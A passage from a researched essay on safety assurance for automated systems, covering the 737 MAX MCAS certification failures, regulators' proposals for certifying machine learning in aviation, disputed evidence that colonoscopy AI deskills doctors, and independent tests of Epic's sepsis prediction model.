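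The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because the aircraft was American. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined the reasoning behind the rating. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force immediately and follow a memorised procedure. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing told the NTSB that it used them across all its models.

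Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that would trigger MCAS. The test pilots felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not experience the shaking column or the speed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor would also set off. The accident crews faced all of these at once. After Boeing extended MCAS in 2016, it repeated the pilot evaluation and kept the same rating.

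The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other manufacturers to redo any assessment that relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly, this time taking every likely alert into account. It also recommended that the FAA develop methods to test such assumptions and require cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most. The findings were preliminary, and the NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that they did not include an analysis of the pilots' actions.

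The problem predated the 737 MAX. A joint FAA and industry study had reported in 2002 that manufacturers lacked methods for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. The BEA had criticised much the same assumption after Air France 447, and the NTSB also made this comparison.

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the earlier Lion Air crew, which saved its flight, went through several activations before using the cutout switches, then switched the motor back on. Some defenders of the aircraft argued that competent pilots could have saved both of the flights that crashed. But a certification target has to hold for the pilots airlines actually employ, including those who are confused, and one good outcome in three falls far short of that.

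### From requirement to code and test

DO-178C is the main industry standard for aviation software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains its central rule, *traceability*. At level A, engineers must trace every requirement for the aircraft system down through more detailed software requirements to the source code and tests, and trace every piece of code back up to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts as a defect even if it works. A manufacturer must support its claims with evidence, and where the software level requires independent review, someone other than the person who produced the evidence must review it.

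Traceability works well for finding missing functions, untested functions and code that no requirement covers, but it does not show whether the requirements are sound. MCAS appears to have done what Boeing specified: it lowered the nose when the sensor indicated a high angle of attack. Even perfect traceability would only have linked that behaviour to a requirement that took too little account of a faulty sensor.

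### Delegation to the manufacturer

The FAA checks only some of this evidence itself. American law lets it appoint private individuals and companies to approve work on its behalf, and since 2009 Boeing has run a unit of its own employees who do this. They act for the FAA but Boeing pays them, which creates a conflict of interest that auditors also face.

There are good reasons to delegate this work. The engineers who know most about a new flight-control system usually work for the company that designed it, and certifying an airliner generates more paperwork than a government office can review. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in early 2020 that the certification system was sound and that delegation should continue. Airliners certified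 under delegation also have a very good safety record, although that record can't show whether closer government review would have made them safer.

The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, it first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, but key FAA engineers said they did not. Information had failed to pass between FAA offices as well as from Boeing to the FAA.

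The House transportation committee found that, in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees are useful to the regulator because of what they know as insiders, so delegation loses much of its value if they don't pass on bad news.

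Boeing also admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The group, which sets pilot training, had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals. The two pilots were acting for Boeing, not as FAA delegates, so ending delegation alone would not have prevented the deception.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind an airliner's critical features before delegating the related safety findings. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with those employees.

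These changes closely fit the failures, but there is less evidence that they worked. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegation unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. The Act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system, but in 2022 Congress exempted two further versions of the 737 MAX on condition that Boeing made other improvements. The *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), this year's programme from the EU safety agency EASA, includes a new task to bring alerting systems on already certified large aircraft up to current standards as far as possible.

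The clearest repair was to MCAS itself, which now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't hold the nose up with the control column. These changes make safety less dependent on the crew responding perfectly, whether or not the delegation system changes. The aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020.

### Why a neural network does not fit

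A neural network computes its output using many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well on examples. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller for the European regulator, lists possible cockpit uses, such as spotting other aircraft or guiding a landing by camera. If a manufacturer requires such a network to recognise a runway in haze, no particular weight implements that requirement. The program that runs the network may be short and fully traceable, but it reveals almost nothing about what the network will do in haze.

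Zietsman attributes the difficulty mainly to AI being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. That applies to language models that choose their words partly at random. But a runway detector with fixed weights usually gives the same answer to the same image, and engineers still cannot trace its behaviour to its requirements. EASA (2026) gave a better explanation in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators: the behaviour of such a model cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it.

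Testing alone cannot establish the reliability required of systems whose failure would be most severe. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Nobody can test conventional software for that long either, so certification relies on disciplined development instead, but a neural network lacks much of what that process examines.

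Some networks are easier to check. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses a neural network in place of a large table of correct manoeuvres. Because the table specifies the right answer everywhere, engineers can use mathematical methods to check that the network matches it across all inputs. However, Zietsman notes that the result holds only under the table's assumptions, which include perfect sensors. Networks that recognise runways cannot be checked this way because no such table exists for that task.

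### What the regulators propose

Under EASA's approach, *learning assurance*, developers collect evidence about how they chose and labelled the data, how they trained the model, and how the finished model performs within a defined set of operating conditions. The agency first wrote part of this approach into a special condition, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* (2022), because its existing specifications did not adequately cover matters such as explainability. On 10 November 2025, it published a general proposal, NPA 2025-07, designed to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

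The proposal is not yet law. Consultation closed in February 2026, and EASA plans the final decision for 2027. Separate rules will adapt the framework to particular parts of aviation, some not until 2028. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also published draft technical guidance with a wider scope, which covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present, and took comments until 12 August.

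Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group behind the proposal included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon. The companies bring expertise that a regulator lacks, which is also why the FAA delegates certification work, and involving them carries a similar risk. The bigger practical gap is in methods. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA tells developers which objectives to meet but offers no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them.

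EASA seems to have absorbed the main lesson of the MAX. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Waller lists the risk of deskilling among the subjects of its ethics assessment. These are sensible concerns, but Boeing would probably have answered the question about the human role with a confident yes. The question's usefulness depends largely on whether EASA demands tests with realistic alarms and ordinary pilots.

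The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours introducing AI in small steps, starting with low-risk uses. It separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The distinction matters because existing certification approves a particular design, and a learning system soon no longer matches the design that was approved. The roadmap sets out principles and plans but no binding requirements.

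Both regulators expect to rely on a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, from the engineering bodies SAE in America and EUROCAE in Europe. It is still in development, and Zietsman gives December 2026 as the target date. He says that under the standard, engineers would trace the origin of data and models instead of lines of code, and would show that performance stays within statistical limits.

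### Applying aviation's rules to the documents that govern AI

Zietsman accepts that aviation's rules do not work for the AI system itself. He proposes applying them to the documents that govern it, such as a system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to a language model. A prompt's text stays fixed while the model's answers vary, so a reviewer can check the prompt before use. Following aviation, he wants each instruction linked to a way of verifying it and to a statement of what evidence would be sufficient. He also wants the document to state when it stops being valid.

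The idea of an expiry condition comes from DO-330, the standard for software tools that engineers use in certification. If the tool changes, its approval must be reviewed. If only its operating environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. Most companies, by contrast, assume a prompt still works until something goes wrong, even after the underlying model has changed.

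A complete document cannot make a language model follow it, as Zietsman concedes. He claims only that the document would give people a clear trigger for review. He also observes that in ordinary software, programmers tend to discover gaps in the requirements when they try to write the code, whereas a language model will produce an answer regardless. He takes this as a reason to check the document more carefully, but it is equally a reason to expect less from the check, since aviation's requirements documents are useful largely because the code and tests have to agree with them.

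The MAX exposes a further weakness of expiry conditions, which can ensure a new evaluation but not a thorough one. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were explicit, and the 2016 change to MCAS did prompt a new evaluation. The assumptions remained in place because that evaluation left out the alarms. In a part of the proposal he calls less mature, Zietsman suggests that documents should list their basic assumptions and lapse when those stop holding, but someone would still have to find out that an assumption was false.

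Zietsman's evidence that current documents fall short comes from PromptQ, a scoring tool he designed. In a sample of 34 files, 37% scored below half marks on an earlier version of the tool with five criteria, and 94% did so on the present version with seven. Much of that increase comes from the change in scoring, since one of the added criteria is whether the document specifies when to review it, and every file scored zero on that. AI models did the scoring. Zietsman acknowledges that it is circular to use his own tool to find the gap it was built to fill, and he has no data linking low scores to actual failures.

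The finding about review dates is more reliable than the totals, because anyone can check 34 files for one. A company could also act on it without PromptQ, by recording which model version it tested a prompt with and repeating the tests whenever the model changes.

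## AI-assisted colonoscopy and the disputed evidence of deskilling

Certifying an automated system does not show how years of using it will affect people's skills. Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for their airline pilots, but colonoscopy researchers can use a standard measure of how often doctors find growths in the bowel. Three research groups have used such measures to track how doctors perform without AI after its introduction. A Polish group found a marked fall, while groups in Japan and Norway found none.

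### How the software works

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer but can usually be removed on the spot. The *adenoma detection rate* is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, but the measure is indirect. A colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma counts as much as one that finds several large ones, and the rate also depends on the patients, since men and older people have more adenomas.

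Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Some never come into the camera's view, and others appear on the screen without the doctor noticing. Computer-aided detection helps only with those that appear on the screen. A neural network trained on labelled colonoscopy images analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the camera and decides whether the box marks a real growth.

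Randomised trials generally favour the software. A pooled analysis of 48 trials, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, estimated relative increases in the detection rate of 26% with ENDO-AID, the system in the Polish study, and 15% with GI Genius, the one in Norway. Experienced doctors may gain less. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a trial with ten long-serving examiners, the rates were 34.5% with a different system and 32.9% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found a significant gain only in an exploratory subgroup, and that gain came from very small adenomas.

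### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment automatically switched the AI on some days and off on others, so doctors still did many procedures unaided. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly three months before the AI was introduced with those from three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after its introduction to give doctors time to get used to it.

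The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, with the AI off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), where 1 means no change.

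Detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest most of the missing adenomas were less dangerous.

The results with the AI switched on are harder to reconcile with deskilling. The doctors then found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. In an earlier randomised trial, this device increased the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms, which would have raised the old rate to about 34%. If the doctors had merely become dependent on the software, their results should have suffered mainly when it was off. Lower detection both with and without the AI suggests that something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work.

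Both the patients and the endoscopists' workload had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic procedures. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over a period of similar length. Patients in the later group examined without AI had a median age of 59, against 62 earlier, and the statistical adjustment for age only distinguished people under 60 from everyone else. For more than a third of patients, the researchers did not know why a doctor had ordered the colonoscopy. Busier endoscopists may also have inspected the bowel faster, but there were no data on inspection times. However, Budzyń and colleagues noted that the later group included more men, which should have raised the adenoma detection rate.

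The doctors' performance could still explain the shortfall both with and without AI. An endoscopist who comes to rely on the software's boxes may expose less of the bowel lining, and the software cannot mark polyps that never appear on camera. The comparison with the earlier rate therefore weakens the case for deskilling but does not refute it.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that could be due to chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started high. People tend to return towards their average after an unusually good few months, and Budzyń and colleagues accepted that this might explain the large falls at those centres. It would explain the overall fall only if the months before the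 AI arrived had been unusually good across the four centres together.

### No decline in Japan or Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. There were 53 doctors, according to an author commentary (2026). Half of the examination rooms had the software, and the centre spread patients evenly across all the rooms. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 examined with AI and 2,356 without. They tracked the doctors' progress with a running total that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than a benchmark rate and falls when they find them less often. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant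 change.

An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for a single-centre study whose team included developers of the software. Doctors can also improve over three years for many reasons, and such gains could hide a loss caused by AI. The editorial also described the fall in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was experienced.

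Henry and East (2026) raised a different worry in a later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They pointed out that the Japanese doctors had found more invasive cancers and high-grade adenomas without the software than with it, and suggested that the boxes might draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, too large for a doctor to need help seeing them. The team thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause.

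The raw counts support part of each argument. The two groups were the same size, and the doctors found almost as many high-grade adenomas with AI (72) as without it (79). The percentages in the letters, 3.0% and 4.6%, make the gap look larger, apparently because they are shares of all growths found and not of patients. The difference in invasive cancers, 16 with AI and 31 without it, is harder to dismiss. If Henry and East are right, a detection rate could stay the same while doctors became worse at the most important part of their job.

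Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous procedures, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopist found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, with size judged by eye against an instrument of known size.

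Among the experienced doctors, the figure was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The unadjusted odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish odds ratio was 0.70 unadjusted and 0.69 adjusted, so adjustment hardly affects the comparison. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
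| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies analysed | 1,443, all unaided | 4,712, half of them unaided | 5,013 over three phases |
| Length of study | 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
| Use of AI | On some days, off on others | In some rooms, not in others | None, then throughout a phase, then none |
| Measure | Patients with an adenoma | Patients with an adenoma, tracked over time | Patients with a growth of 5 mm or more |
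| Unaided result | 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%; less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |
| Doctors who never used AI, for comparison | None | None | None |

### Which explanations survive

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28% to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, so it doesn't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this wide about 7% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the two published intervals.

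Pedersen and colleagues proposed that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors did their unaided procedures while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any harm might have worn off. This is plausible, but the Japanese doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not decline. The Japanese result also counts against explaining the difference by the choice of measure. The Norwegian figures start at 5 mm, so they would not show a loss confined to very small adenomas, but the Japanese figures should have shown it.

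Changes in the patients and workload at the Polish centres remain a strong alternative explanation, because they could have lowered the rate whether the AI was on or off. But AI may have lowered unaided detection in Poland, and ordinary learning may have masked a similar effect in Japan. None of the three studies can settle this, because none had a group of similar doctors who worked through the same months without AI.

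If the AI did cause the Polish fall in detection, complacency is probably a better description than deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues argued that a general time trend was unlikely because doctors this experienced would not change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if they lost an ability built up over decades that quickly, especially while doing nearly half of their procedures unaided. Attention could lapse much faster. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) cited in a letter about the Polish study, endoscopists' eyes travelled less over the screen when they had AI assistance. A doctor who carried that habit into days without AI would find less, and might recover soon after the AI was gone.

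In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more benign interpretation, "skill reallocation". When the software reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort scanning the picture and more exposing the whole lining or deciding what to remove. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong. But if the Polish doctors had redirected their effort usefully, one might expect good results with the AI on, and a detection rate of 25.3% is not obviously good.

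In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for better trials. Mori also worked on the Norwegian study, so the two sides of the disagreement overlap. Sánchez, who searched four databases in July and August 2026, classed the evidence for lost skill as a "signal" rather than a demonstrated effect.

### Benefits in American veterans' hospitals

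Budzyń and colleagues also questioned the trials that favour AI. If the same doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others, exposure might worsen their unaided results and make the software look better than it is. A study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans, largely avoids this problem. Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 facilities that received the software with 97 that had not yet received it. Facilities received the software in random order, and the analysis covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

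The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The odds ratio for the software was 1.22 (1.15 to 1.28). Doctors at the comparison sites had no devices from the programme, so it is hard to attribute the difference between the groups to AI having weakened those doctors' skills. Doctors with high starting rates improved about as much as those with low ones. This differs from the Norwegian result with the same make of device, perhaps because the American figures count adenomas of any size.

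These results show that AI can raise detection while it is available, but not whether it weakens unaided performance, and Dominitz and colleagues left the question of deskilling open. The researchers had no record of which procedures used the software and no data on the size of growths. They found no improvement in the detection of serrated lesions, a flatter type of growth that can also become cancer. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, one in four of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey worried about relying on the software too much.

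A health service that always has working software might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for better detection. That loss is harder to justify where the software breaks down, doctors move to hospitals without it, or it misses a kind of growth that doctors have stopped looking for.

### What trainees learn

The studies of experienced doctors cannot show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the start. The most direct evidence on this comes from Kraków, and it is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 procedures that each doctor then did without AI, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients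 and serrated lesions in 12.5%, compared with 30.3% and 7.1% for the other group.

This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the study compares only three doctors with three others, so it is smaller than its 6,000 patients make it look. The doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, and individual endoscopists differ widely, so one or two naturally careful people in the AI-trained group could have produced much of the gap.

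The seven less experienced Norwegians improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. In the last phase, without AI, they reached 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase, and the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. They might have learned either more or less in that time without AI.

Stronger experiments exist outside medicine. In the Anthropic trial, software engineers who had used an AI assistant did worse in a quiz afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar result among about 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their marks in a later exam without AI by 17%.

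How far this applies to a trainee doctor depends on how much of the task the AI does. The engineers' assistant could supply the solution. A colonoscopy trainee still has to steer the camera, expose the lining and judge each box the software draws, and may learn from the boxes what a flat adenoma looks like. Laboratory tests on the tissue then show whether the growth was an adenoma. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers an experiment in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved considerably. Detection software may fall between the coding assistant and this coaching.

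The Anthropic result is more relevant to a junior doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis before forming their own. The engineers who used AI were weakest at finding errors, and a supervising doctor needs the equivalent skill to catch a model's mistakes. But the trial covered only one task, while doctors train under supervision for years.

### Proposals for practice without AI

Both letters about the Polish study recommended that doctors sometimes work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggested periods of routine work or simulation without it, and separate audits of each doctor's performance with and without AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov wanted regular AI-free sessions for trainees, structured competence tests, and specific teaching on serrated lesions. The Polish researchers mentioned techniques that make doctors think before accepting the AI's suggestion.

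The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) recommends that doctors first become competent in standard endoscopy, then learn how the AI works and how it can bias their judgement. It also recommends continuous monitoring of performance. If the software is always on, however, an ordinary detection rate measures the doctor and the machine together, so a hospital would need separate audits of performance without AI to notice any loss of unaided skill.

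AI-free sessions closely resemble the hand flying that the FAA recommends on ordinary flights, and unaided tests resemble pilots' simulator checks. It is less clear whether medicine borrowed either practice from aviation. Van de Sande and colleagues compared AI to calculators and autopilot, and the Polish researchers cited evidence that automation had weakened pilots' manual skills, but neither letter proposing AI-free practice cited an aviation rule. For now, the comparison with flying is an analogy. To adopt aviation's approach, medicine would also need someone to decide how much practice is enough, schedule it and check the results, as airlines and their regulators do for simulator training.

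There is little evidence that the remedies work. The letters cited no trial of AI-free sessions, and Mori and colleagues based the curriculum on a formal expert consensus process. In the Polish study, doctors did 648 of 1,382 procedures without the software after it was introduced, which is far more unaided practice than occasional sessions would provide. If AI caused the fall, that much practice did not prevent it, and if AI did not cause it, the study gives little reason to introduce the sessions.

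Practice without AI may also harm some patients. If the gain in the veterans' hospitals is typical, doctors who switched the software off for 1,000 colonoscopies would find adenomas in roughly 40 to 50 fewer patients. The harm would be smaller with doctors whom AI doesn't help, as it apparently didn't help the experienced Norwegians. Hospitals could avoid most of the harm by testing doctors on recorded colonoscopies without the boxes, although this would not test how well they steer the camera.

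A better trial would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year or more, then measure how well both groups perform without it. The veterans' hospitals had a potential comparison group for such a trial, because many of their doctors worked at sites that had not yet received the software. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that the results had persuaded the service to buy devices for all its facilities, so it no longer has sites without them for comparison.

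## A hospital sepsis alert and the limits of approval before use

The American veterans' health service compared 139 sites before it decided to buy colonoscopy software for all its facilities. By contrast, hundreds of American hospitals switched on a program that warns of sepsis before outsiders had tested it properly, and without a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the body's organs. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of treatment delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the first signs, such as fever and confusion, also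 occur in many other illnesses. A program that checks every patient's record around the clock could plausibly save many lives.

### How the Epic model spread and what Michigan found

Epic Systems sells electronic health records, and by 2021 it supplied 56% of American hospitals and health systems. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model combines laboratory results, medications and other data into a score from 0 to 100. Staff see an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set. The model came as part of the record system, so hospitals that already used Epic had little reason to look for another.

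In June 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an independent test of the model, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The team measured how well the model separated patients with sepsis from the rest, using the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The team found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

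The team also counted alerts at a threshold of 6, which lay within Epic's recommended range:

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 (true alerts) | 6,128 (false alerts) | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 (missed cases) | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. There were so many false alarms partly because sepsis is uncommon. The model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of those without it, but there were 14 times as many without it. If 30% of patients had had sepsis, the same two rates would have made about 45% of the alerts correct. The model missed so many cases because it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. It could catch more cases only by flagging far more patients without sepsis.

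Most of the true alerts also added little, because only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of those 183.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUCs. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised them. It even used antibiotics as an input, so it could easily produce a high score after a doctor had already prescribed them for suspected sepsis, when the score was nearly useless.

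Later research supports this explanation. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic model was 87% accurate overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses needed a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This is a fair point, since 38 checks may be worthwhile for a chance to treat one overlooked case of a deadly disease. But this only works if staff keep reading the alerts, and according to the commentary, staff at one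 large health system acknowledged just 13% of them in 2023. A higher threshold would reduce the burden, but the model, which already misses two-thirds of cases, would then miss even more.

### Later tests and the revised model

Harris Health, the public hospital system in Houston, introduced the model in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan results appeared. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the following year's 145,885 visits to its two emergency departments. Of the model's 7,183 alerts, 2,253 (31%) were for patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay, and the model missed 3,180 cases. The share of correct alerts was higher than in Michigan, but half of the correct alerts came after the sepsis had begun. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of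 Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests of the original model, so it was useful at some hospitals and worse than guessing at others.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version beat the original on every measure at every site. On the same patients, the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92.

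To compare the sites, the researchers chose for each one the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
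| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Even the better model gives mostly false alarms. One hospital also cannot simply copy another's settings, because Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of cases at Michigan. The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis than developed it in hospital, and worse at the two specialist university hospitals, where patients have more complicated conditions.

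The last row of the table reflects Epic's advice not to use scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. The test left out patients who already had sepsis by then. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%. Doctors may have recognised many of these patients on arrival without the model's help, but the 60% figure is still not the share of all sepsis cases that the model finds.

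Epic told the researchers that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### A system with better results

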